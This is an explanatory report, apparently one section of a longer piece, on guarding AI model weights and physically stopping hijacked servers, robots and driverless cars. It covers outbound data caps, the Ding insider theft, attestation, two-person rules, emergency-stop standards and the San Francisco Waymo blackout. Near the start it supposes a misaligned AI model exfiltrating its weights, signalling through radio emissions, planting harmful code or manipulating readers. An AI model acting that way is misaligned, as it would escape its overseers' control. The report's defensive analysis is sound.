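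The draft also has no measures specific to misaligned AI models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. Thiergart and colleagues count such a model as an insider threat, and say that defences against foreign states overlap substantially with those against it. That is true of attempts to copy the weights. A cap on outgoing data slows a thief and a model equally, and the racks are shielded partly in case an advanced model could send messages by varying its computer's radio emissions.

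The overlap is smaller for other kinds of harm. A foreign spy has to break into the enclave, but the model is meant to be there, and the company wants it to send answers out all day. Those answers may include programs for experiments that run in confined environments elsewhere on the protected network. A model could put something harmful in those programs, or try to influence the people who read its answers, while its weights stay in the enclave. Future versions of the standard will probably address this more directly.

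### Copying against the clock

Weights are large, so copying them takes time in which their custodians can respond. A model with 500 billion learned numbers, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The copying time is this size divided by the connection speed. At 10 gigabits a second, copying takes 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. At one megabit a second, it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

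The draft adopts intelligence rules that require guards to respond to an intrusion alarm within 5 minutes if secret material is in the open, and within 15 minutes if it is locked in approved containers. The table shows how much of a one-terabyte model could leave in those times.

| Outgoing connection | Time to copy the model | Gone in 5 minutes | Gone in 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 gigabits a second | 20 seconds | All of it | All of it |
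| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 38% | All of it |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 3.8% | 11% |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 0.004% | 0.01% |

A tight cap on how fast data can leave a data centre would give guards more than enough time to reach the hardware and interrupt the copying of model weights. At the speeds common inside data centres, the copying would finish before any guard could arrive.

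But these alarms detect people, using sensors on the entrances and motion detectors in the room. They would not go off if an intruder copied the weights over the network, so the response times apply more directly to a burglar. If a burglar copied the weights to a portable drive at two gigabytes a second, the copy would take a little over eight minutes. Guards who arrived within five minutes would interrupt it, but guards who took fifteen would be too late. A running server can't be locked in a safe, so the five-minute limit seems right for an AI data centre.

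For copying over a network, the time before anyone notices usually matters more than the time guards need to arrive. If S is the size of the model in bits, r the outgoing speed, D the delay before someone notices and A the time needed to act, then the copy remains incomplete as long as

r × (D + A) < S

If custodians notice and stop a theft within 15 minutes in total, a thief can't copy all of a one-terabyte model at speeds below 8.9 gigabits a second. If nobody notices for a day, the limit falls to about 93 megabits a second, and after 30 days to about 3 megabits. Responding in 5 minutes rather than 15 makes almost no difference if the theft has already been going on for a month.

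A cap is also weaker if the intruder can shrink the file. Engineers routinely store weights with less precision to save memory. Reducing each number from 16 bits to 4 would cut the copying time at one megabit a second from 93 days to 23, though the model would lose some quality. An intruder who controlled ten enclaves with the same model could take a tenth from each and finish the full-size copy in just over nine days. A company that relies on a cap therefore has to keep few copies of the model and monitor the total data leaving all of them.

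The cap on outgoing data also limits legitimate use. One megabit per second carries about 31,000 word fragments per second at four bytes each, enough for roughly 600 simultaneous conversations at 50 fragments per second. That might suit a research team but not a public chatbot with millions of users. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave. They have not yet set a figure for the cap, which each company would have to match to the size of its model.

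The calculation also shows why the storage media need their own custodians. Someone who walks out with a one-terabyte drive in ten minutes has moved the data at over 13 gigabits a second, faster than the network connection that the cap was supposed to replace. Encryption makes the drive useless without its key, but a typical key is only 256 bits long, so it could pass through a one-megabit connection in less than a thousandth of a second or leave on a scrap of paper. The cap can't protect the key, so the company has to split it between people or lock it inside hardware.

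### Linwei Ding's files and borrowed badge

The best-documented recent theft from an AI company shows how long an insider can go unnoticed. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for the data centres where it trains its models. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. He copied their contents into a note-taking application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

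Google compared the places where employees scanned their badges with the places from which they logged in, and a mismatch was supposed to alert the security team. Ding was in China in December 2023. Prosecutors alleged that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to his American office on the 4th, 6th and 8th of that month. The colleague told Google that Ding had asked for the scans so that he would seem to be at work.

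Google noticed a new upload Ding had made from China on 2 December and questioned him about it. He signed a statement saying he had deleted everything, but did not mention the earlier files. Google discovered them only on 29 December, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company. It then reviewed its camera footage and saw the colleague with the badge. By then, Ding had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing.

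In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes the material as detailed information about Google's chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria as writing that the evidence merely suggested that Ding had come to want to "make money off the Chinese government".

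The seven theft convictions stand, though Ding is appealing. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Each count carried a maximum of ten years in prison. AI companies probably shouldn't count on the threat of prison to deter the next insider.

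Ding took documents, not model weights, and a cap on outgoing data would hardly have slowed him. If his 1,000 files averaged one megabyte each, they would have passed through a one-megabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain that this kind of knowledge is hard to guard because a company can gather its weights on a few secure servers, but its techniques are spread across code, documents, conversations and the memories of its staff. Between 2012 and 2023, better techniques alone halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival who learns a company's techniques may be able to train a comparable model without stealing one.

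The delay before Google noticed is more relevant to the weights. Google discovered Ding's first upload about 19 months after it happened. In that time, a one-megabit-per-second connection running continuously could carry more than six terabytes. Even a very tight cap on transfer speed would therefore fail against an insider who stayed hidden as long as Ding did, unless someone also tracked the total amount of data sent.

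A two-person rule usually relies on a record that two people were present, but a badge reader only records badges, and one person can carry two. The draft standard's entrances are meant to prevent this by controlling how people pass through and requiring more than one proof of identity. Ding's colleague may have thought that scanning his badge was a small lie about attendance, and someone willing to do that favour might still be willing to sign a log for him.

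### The case for keeping people out

Some designers prefer to protect the weights by letting almost nobody near them. Google encloses some of its racks so that staff on the data-centre floor cannot reach the machines. The experts RAND interviewed in 2024 agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. For Level 3, RAND advises reducing the number of people with access to the weights and requiring those who keep access to work through software that doesn't let them copy the file.

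Shared buildings make the problem worse. A company that rents space in someone else's data centre has to let in the landlord's electricians and cooling engineers, and it can't control whom the neighbouring tenants employ. It can escort visitors inside its own cage, but someone in the meter room or under the floor may be able to reach its cables without entering. The company would struggle to meet the draft standard's requirements for sealed rooms and constant escorts unless it took over a whole hall.

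RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a building designed only to run finished models and protect them from the most capable states. The building would have strictly divided systems connected through data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. A simple diode is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no software can send anything back. Because answering questions requires data to go both in and out, the site would need separate one-way paths, which designers could restrict differently. The outgoing path would still need a limit or a filter, because a diode pointing outwards can carry weights as easily as answers.

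The building would also have fixed software and restricted physical access. With fixed software, people would carry in fewer updates and technicians would have less reason to visit. RAND says companies could build such sites today with proven technology. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, since the restrictions make them unsuitable for most other uses. They would be especially awkward for a company that changes its models every few weeks.

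These arguments are strong where they concern access to the weights, but much weaker as arguments against having custodians at all. The breaker and the outgoing fibre can be outside the room, where a custodian could cut the power or unplug the fibre without touching a server or knowing a key. That custodian could shut down the enclave without having access to the weights.

That arrangement would also solve a communication problem with the Red Zones. Nobody inside one may carry a mobile phone, so an outside investigator who discovers that the model is attacking a hospital has no quick way to reach the people beside the model's hardware. Custodians outside the shielding could have an ordinary telephone. But a saboteur could also reach the controls more easily there, so the controls would need their own locked room and guard.

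### Hardware that guards the weights itself

Engineers can also build some of a custodian's work into the chips. The draft standard calls for AI chips that receive the weights in encrypted form, decrypt them only inside the chip and encrypt anything sensitive before it leaves. An intruder with full control of the surrounding server still could not read the weights. If the chip detected someone cutting into it or probing its memory, it could erase its secrets. A thief who carried away a rack of such chips would therefore be unable to extract the weights.

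The chips would also support attestation, a way for a machine to prove what it is and what software it started with. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip. As the chip starts up, it calculates a short fingerprint of its software and signs the fingerprint with its key. Any change to the code would change the fingerprint. Someone elsewhere can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the approved one before sending the chip any weights.

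Attestation would let custodians learn which software a server had started with, which no one can tell by looking at its lights or measuring its power. It can also guard against the kind of deception used at Natanz, where Stuxnet could play back recorded readings to the staff because nothing in the readings showed when they had been made. A checker sends the chip a new random number each time and requires it in the signed reply, so an old recording will not pass. Custodians would have to do the checking on a separate device that the intruder does not control.

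Existing chips fall short of this. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips relies on a secure area in the server's main processor, and that the makers of commercial chips do not claim their products can withstand physical attacks. An intruder might also leak the weights by combining approved operations that are each harmless alone. Researchers have proposed chips that accept operations only in an approved order, or that run only large, pre-checked blocks of them. Chip designers need years to add such features, and a company cannot add most of them to chips it has already bought.

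| Task | Custodian | Attestation and sealed chips |
|---|---|---|
| Check which software started | Cannot see it | Can prove it |
| Keep a stolen machine from revealing its weights | Can only prevent the theft | Can erase the keys |
| Notice an extra cable or a missing machine | Can see it | Mostly cannot |
| Resist bribery and threats | Varies from person to person | Moves the problem to whoever holds the signing keys |
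| Stop an approved model that misbehaves | Can cut the power | Cannot recognise the problem |

The last row is the most important for loss of control, in which human oversight no longer adequately constrains an AI system. Attestation confirms that the approved model is running on the approved software, so every check will pass even if the approved model is itself the danger. Sealed hardware could also make an investigation harder, because it hides memory from the company's own engineers unless they planned a way to inspect it.

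A chip that erases its keys when it detects tampering can also serve as an off switch, because it cannot load the weights again without those keys. But an attacker could use the same feature for sabotage by triggering the tamper detection. The company would need to keep a backup of the weights in another guarded room and protect that copy too.

### One person to stop, two to release

NIST, the US standards agency, warns in its description of dual authorisation that organisations requiring two approvals should consider the risk "when immediate responses are necessary to ensure public and environmental safety". The draft standard reprints this warning but does not explain what it means for AI. Under the standard, each company decides which commands need two people, with an emphasis on those involving weights and keys.

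It should be hard to release the weights and easy to stop the machines. If one person wrongly copies the weights out of the enclave, the company may never regain control of them, whereas a power cut made wrongly by one person loses the company money only until it restarts. The earlier arithmetic on custodians under an attacker's influence supports the same conclusion.

| Action | People needed | If it is a mistake |
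|---|---|---|
| Unplug the outgoing fibre | One | Users lose access until someone reconnects it |
| Cut power to the enclave | One | Computing time is lost |
| Reconnect or restart | Two | A hijacked system may resume |
| Raise the limit on outgoing data | Two | The weights may leak unnoticed |
| Copy the weights to storage media | Two | The weights may be gone for good |
| Destroy the last copy | Two | The model is gone for good |

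Destroying the last copy of the weights should require a second person, just as releasing them does, because nobody can reverse it. Cutting the power already ends the emergency, so the custodian has time to find that person.

Letting one person order a shutdown alone matters more when the weights can leave quickly. If a custodian sees a suspicious transfer but needs ten minutes to find a colleague to approve the shutdown, a connection of 10 gigabits a second would let out 750 gigabytes, or three-quarters of a one-terabyte model. A connection capped at one megabit a second would let out only 75 megabytes. A company with a strict cap can therefore tolerate a short delay that would be too long for a company serving the public over fast connections.

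Engineers can build most of this rule into the equipment. When the power goes off, the decrypted weights disappear from the chips' working memory, and the chips need a key to load them again. If two custodians each hold half of the key, restarting takes two people without anyone enforcing a policy, but one person can still cut the power at the breaker. The company would have to make sure the chips don't store the complete key where they could use it to restart on their own.

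An attacker might frighten a lone custodian into cutting the power, then exploit the rush to restart the system, when staff are tired, technicians are visiting and keys are out of their safes. The two people who restart the machines should therefore have no deadline, although managers will dislike losing money during the delay. Both should check the software by attestation before entering their halves of the key.

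The draft's rule that two people must always be present could also hinder an emergency shutdown. If one custodian collapses or runs from a fire, the other is alone in the Red Zone, technically in breach of the rules, and may leave without touching the breaker to avoid getting in trouble. The written procedure should state that a lone custodian may always stop the machines, and the company should practise this, because people who have spent years learning never to act alone will find it hard to do so for the first time in an emergency.

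## Stopping a hijacked robot or vehicle from close by

Unlike a server in a rack, a hijacked vehicle may already be moving when a custodian tries to shut it down. In July 2015 the journalist Andy Greenberg was driving a Jeep Cherokee on a highway in St Louis when two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, began operating parts of it from miles away. Greenberg had agreed to the test without knowing what they planned. PBS News Hour showed him failing to turn down the music they were playing. The researchers then disabled the transmission on a stretch of road with no shoulder.

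Greenberg was at the wheel throughout, and some of the controls still worked. Schneier (2015), in *Remotely Hacking a Car While It's Driving*, quotes his account of how he rolled down an exit ramp and restored the transmission by turning the ignition off and on. The researchers also disabled the brakes at low speed. Greenberg pumped the pedal, but the car slid into a ditch.

The pedal was useless because the car's computers could override it. The FBI's *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*, a warning published with the US road-safety regulator, explains that the radio had a mobile-phone connection and was wired to two of the car's internal networks. At 5 to 10 miles an hour, the researchers could shut down the engine, disable the brakes and affect the steering. At any speed, they could control the door locks and turn signals.

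Sitting in the car therefore protected Greenberg only to the extent that its controls still worked. Even the ignition may have worked only because Miller and Valasek were not trying to stop him from regaining control. An attacker could perhaps have disabled the transmission again as soon as it came back. One reader of Schneier's blog asked why Greenberg had not used the parking brake, and another replied that the parking brake on their own car was electronic too.

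The manufacturer, FCA US, had known of a possible weakness for 18 months. According to the chronology it gave the regulator (FCA US, 2015), an outside security test in January 2014 found a communications port that the radio's makers had left open by mistake. After the demonstration, the company recalled 1,416,903 vehicles (FCA US, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, 2017). The mobile carrier blocked the port across its network, but the vehicles still needed new software to close weaknesses that an attacker could exploit from nearby.

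Owners could install the software from a USB drive sent by post. FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report* (2017) shows that about a quarter of the vehicles still lacked the remedy in April 2016, eight months after the first letters went out, but nearly 99% had it by July 2017, a good result for a recall. The FBI also warned that criminals might post malicious USB drives to owners, who could then carry the attack past the blocked network by hand, like the technicians at Natanz.

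### The industrial emergency stop

A factory machine usually has a control that does what the Jeep's brake pedal could not. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization also known as ISO 13850, sets out how an emergency stop must work:

- A single human action, such as pressing a button, triggers it.
- It is available at all times and overrides all other functions in every operating mode, without impairing protective ones such as fire suppression or the release of a trapped person.
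- The machine stays stopped until someone resets the device by hand, and no start command has any effect before then.
- Resetting the device does not restart the machine.
- Nobody should have to weigh the consequences before pressing the button.

The stop has to override every other function because the person at the button may not know what the machine is doing or which mode it is in. If one mode could block the stop, the button would sometimes fail for reasons that person could not see. An intruder who has taken over the machine controls its other functions and would use any that could cancel the stop.

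The last rule is harder to meet in a data centre, where a custodian will hesitate to press the emergency power-off button, knowing it could cost the company millions. A worker who halts a conveyor belt usually stops production for only a few minutes.

A second standard, IEC 60204-1 from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electrical equipment. It defines three categories of stop, according to *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems*, a guide from the supplier Motor Control Warehouse. ISO 13850 allows the first two for emergencies.

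| Category | What the machine does | Emergency use | In a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power to its motors immediately | Yes | Software cannot drive the motors any further |
| 1 | Slows down under power, then loses it | Yes | An intruder may interfere with the slowing |
| 2 | Stops but keeps its power | No | An intruder may be able to start it again |

Category 0 suits a machine that can coast to a halt. A heavy spinning part might coast for minutes, so the machine's designers may choose category 1 and use the motor as a brake. The choice depends on a risk assessment, which in most factories covers accidents rather than intruders.

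An approved emergency stop may send its signal through a safety computer rather than a hardwired circuit, because ISO 13850 refers designers to another standard that covers programmable electronics. Even a very reliable safety computer may be open to tampering if it shares a network with the rest of the machine.

The standard also forbids designers from using the emergency stop as a substitute for other safeguards. An emergency stop works only after someone has noticed the danger and reached the button, whereas a fence around a robot arm protects people even if nobody is watching.

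### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Cutting the power stops a robot arm, but it makes a humanoid robot fall over, because a humanoid stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints. ISO 13850 requires an emergency stop to halt dangerous movement "without creating additional hazards", and a falling robot is a hazard.

A robot that topples when stopped may hit the person who pressed the button. The custodian has to stand within arm's length, roughly 70 centimetres, to reach a button on the robot's body. A robot 1.7 metres tall can strike anyone within about 1.7 metres as it topples, or further if its arms are stretched out.

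A category 1 stop would let the robot sit or kneel before losing power. But this requires working balance software, which the intruder may control. Designers have to choose between a stop that an intruder cannot prevent and one that puts the robot down gently.

Pressing a stop button could order the robot to sit and also start a hardwired timer that cuts the power through a relay two seconds later, whatever the robot is doing. A robot that was faulty but not hijacked would usually get down safely in that time. A hijacked robot could ignore the order but would still lose power. A separate balance controller with no network connection would be better still, though more expensive.

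Standards for balancing robots are incomplete. In a report on future humanoid standards, the engineering society IEEE (2025) found that most existing robot standards were written for machines that are fixed in place or stable without active control. The ISO proposal for a new standard lists the gaps: the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and a third excludes industrial settings. Companies were already using balancing robots when ISO received the proposal.

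Work on the new standard, ISO 25785-1, began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* by Novanta, a member of the working group. If the group keeps to its schedule, the standard will appear in mid-2028. Experts are still reviewing the current committee draft, ISO's *Robotics*.

Even the finished standard will not cover humanoids in private homes, because its scope is industrial. In a related draft for other mobile robots, ISO defines an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes the public or restricts their access. A visitor to a home will not have been taught where to stand or which button to press, as workers can be.

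### How far a robot travels before someone stops it

A person needs time to notice that a robot is misbehaving, decide to act and press a button. Suppose this takes three seconds, and the robot moves at 1.5 metres a second, a brisk walking pace. It will travel

1.5 × 3 = 4.5 metres

before the stop even begins. If it then takes one more second to slow down steadily, it covers another 0.75 metres. The two-second timer for a humanoid could add up to 3 metres if an intruder kept the robot walking until the power went off.

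A button on the robot's back is therefore in the wrong place for an attendant who starts beside it. By the time the attendant reacts, the button is 4.5 metres away and still moving. An attendant who walks at the robot's pace never reaches it. One who runs at 3 metres a second catches up after three more seconds, when the robot is 9 metres from where it started.

A wall button is always in the same place, but the attendant has to walk to it. If the attendant and the robot both move at 1.5 metres a second, the robot travels an extra metre for every metre the attendant walks, so a button 10 metres away brings the robot's total travel to 14.5 metres. The attendant should wear or hold the stop control instead. A cable would get in the way of a mobile robot, so the control will usually need a radio. An intruder might jam that radio, so a good design would stop the robot whenever the signal disappears,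 though this would cause some false stops.

A stop button can't protect someone standing less than 4.5 metres in front of the robot. That person needs a barrier, like the one that should keep maintenance robots away from a data centre's breakers, or a slower robot. To stop in time with one metre of clearance and the same three-second reaction, the robot could go no faster than about 0.33 metres a second. The speed limit would have to be built into the motors or their power supply, since an intruder could change a limit in software.

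A reaction time of three seconds is also optimistic for an attendant who has watched a robot work normally all day. If the attendant takes ten seconds to look up, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 15 metres in that time.

### When more than one robot is affected

In September 2025 the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed security flaws in several four-legged and humanoid robots from Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer. The flaws let an attacker within range of a robot's short-range radio take full control of the robot. A compromised robot could then infect other Unitree robots nearby without further action by the attacker. Unitree said later that month that it had completed most of the fixes.

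The attack could reach such a robot from the street or from another robot in the same room, even if the robot was kept off the internet. By the time an attendant stopped one infected robot, it might already have infected another.

The number of robots per attendant matters as much as reaction time. Suppose one attendant looks after ten robots, all of which start to misbehave at once, and needs ten seconds to reach and stop each one. The last robot runs for 100 seconds and could travel 150 metres. A single control that stopped all ten would limit each to 4.5 metres. ISO 13850 allows one emergency stop to cover a group of machines, provided the person at the button can tell which machines it controls. If robots can infect one another, it makes sense for that group to include every robot within radio range.

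The EU's new Machinery Regulation addresses the shortage of attendants through remote supervision. It adds a "supervisory function" for autonomous mobile machinery, according to a summary by the European standards body CEN. The networking company HMS Networks describes this function as safe remote stopping and says a supervisor must be able to receive information about the machine from a distance. This should help when a robot breaks down far from anyone. In a takeover, however, the intruder may already control the supervisor's channel, so a remote stop cannot replace a stop triggered from close by.

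### Isolating the buses in Oslo

After its 2025 bus tests, Ruter warned that a bus made by the Chinese manufacturer Yutong could be shut down remotely through the control system for its battery and power supply. Ruter found that Yutong could reach this system over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card. The Dutch bus in the test, made by VDL, could not receive software updates wirelessly, so it did not have this weakness.

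In such a shutdown, a driver could steer the bus to the roadside if the steering and brakes still worked, but could not restart a power system that the manufacturer had disabled. Ruter therefore concentrated on the link between the bus's critical systems and the outside world. The bus had only one such link, which made it easy to isolate. Ruter began developing firewalls to keep control local, and a way to delay incoming signals so that staff could examine an update before it reached the bus.

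The delay gives Ruter something close to custody of the software, because its own staff decide when to let a change in. The delay will also hold up urgent security fixes, and staff may not recognise a harmful update. Ruter plans to set stricter security requirements for future purchases, and wants to act before buses gain more driver assistance and autonomy. It compares the functions of today's buses to those of a car from 2016. Closer links between a bus's systems would make the bus harder to isolate.

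### Stalled cars in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The power cut tested whether people standing beside a driverless car could get it out of the way, although no intruder was involved. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm it is safe to go. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the cars crossed 7,000 dark junctions that day without incident.

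At about 5 p.m., requests began to arrive faster than the remote staff could answer them, and some cars waited where they were. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that about 70 of these workers are on duty worldwide for more than 3,000 cars. That is about one for every 43 cars, which is enough only if few cars need help at once.

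In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) counted 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. One car could stop several times, and the total includes ordinary traffic delays, so some accounts were wrong to report 1,500 stranded cars. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself.

People had to fetch the rest. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's roadside teams or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and that first responders had moved two. But *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that first responders recorded at least four incidents in which they moved cars. The agency thinks this is an undercount because emergency crews had more urgent work than recording incidents.

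Nobody outside Waymo knows how long most of the cars stood still. The company declined to say at a public hearing in March 2026, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. The city could give times for a few cases:

- A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Staff first called the company at 5:28 p.m. and were still asking at 5:55 when its team would arrive.
- Another held up a public transport vehicle for 41 minutes.
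- Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, lasting two hours and 36 minutes in total. One call took 53 minutes, most of it on hold.
- Firefighters at the burning substation had to move a car themselves before more crews could get in.

The firefighters were next to the cars but could not simply get in and drive. According to SFMTA, firefighters usually try hand signals first, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If the company's staff cannot move the car remotely, they may release control to the firefighters. Permission to drive therefore depends on a connection to the company, which was overloaded that evening. An intruder inside Waymo's systems could refuse to release the cars.

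The process is much quicker when somebody answers. In March 2026 a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. A police officer in contact with the company took nearly a minute to disengage the automatic driving system and move the car to a garage. Waymo said the episode lasted less than three minutes. Even at three minutes a car, freeing 829 cars would take more than 41 hours of work, not counting travel between them.

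Waymo's cars can now recognise an area with a blackout, which reduces the number of requests, and the company has set up an alert for sudden surges in requests. Starting in July 2026, a California law also requires operators of driverless cars to let first responders reach a human within 30 seconds. These changes should help in the next power cut, but they would not help much if the company had lost control of its cars, because the person who answered the phone could not release them.

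An emergency stop would not have helped in San Francisco, because the cars had already stopped. A vehicle's custodian also has to be able to move it. Letting anyone drive the cars without the company's permission would solve that problem but make them easy to steal. One compromise would be a sealed mechanical release that disconnects the driving computer and lets emergency crews, who would carry the key, push or steer the car. Some newer robotaxis have no steering wheel or pedals, so their makers would have to provide another way to move them.

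### The six questions for three machines

The answers below assume that an intruder already controls the machine's ordinary software.

| | Robot with an attendant | Robot in a home | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the custodian notice? | Probably, if it moves strangely | Only if someone is home and awake | A passenger might, but many cars are empty |
| Can they reach the equipment? | Yes, if they carry the stop control | Usually, at the risk of the robot falling on them | Only from inside, or once it has stopped |
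| Do they have a hardwired means to act? | Often, but they should check | Depends on the model | Often not, and a touchscreen does not count |
| Are they authorised and willing? | Yes, with clear instructions | The owner is, but a guest or child may not dare | Police are willing but may need the company's release |
| Is there time? | Not for anyone within 4.5 metres | Rarely, because rooms are small | At 30 miles an hour, it covers 40 metres in three seconds |
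| Is the threat confined to that site? | Not if it spreads by radio | Not if neighbours own the same model | Not if the intruder controls the whole fleet |

The attended robot is the easiest to stop, mainly because factories already train people to press the stop button without asking anyone. Its owner can inexpensively improve this safeguard by giving the attendant a portable stop control and testing that control with the robot's network switched off.

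A home robot runs on a battery, so unplugging its charger won't stop it until the battery is empty. A large hardwired switch that disconnects the battery would let the household stop the robot, but somebody would still have to get close enough to use it. Making the robot light and slow protects people who can't use the switch because they are asleep or too young to understand it. An intruder who only wanted to watch the household through the robot's cameras might never make it move oddly, so the owner would have no reason to use the switch.

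Only a passenger is close enough to stop a driverless car in motion. A hardwired handle that cut power to the motor and applied the brakes mechanically would let the passenger do this, as the emergency handle does on many trains. Passengers would sometimes pull it by mistake or as a joke, and a sudden stop on a fast road could cause a crash. If the car were empty, nobody could pull the handle to protect a pedestrian in its path.
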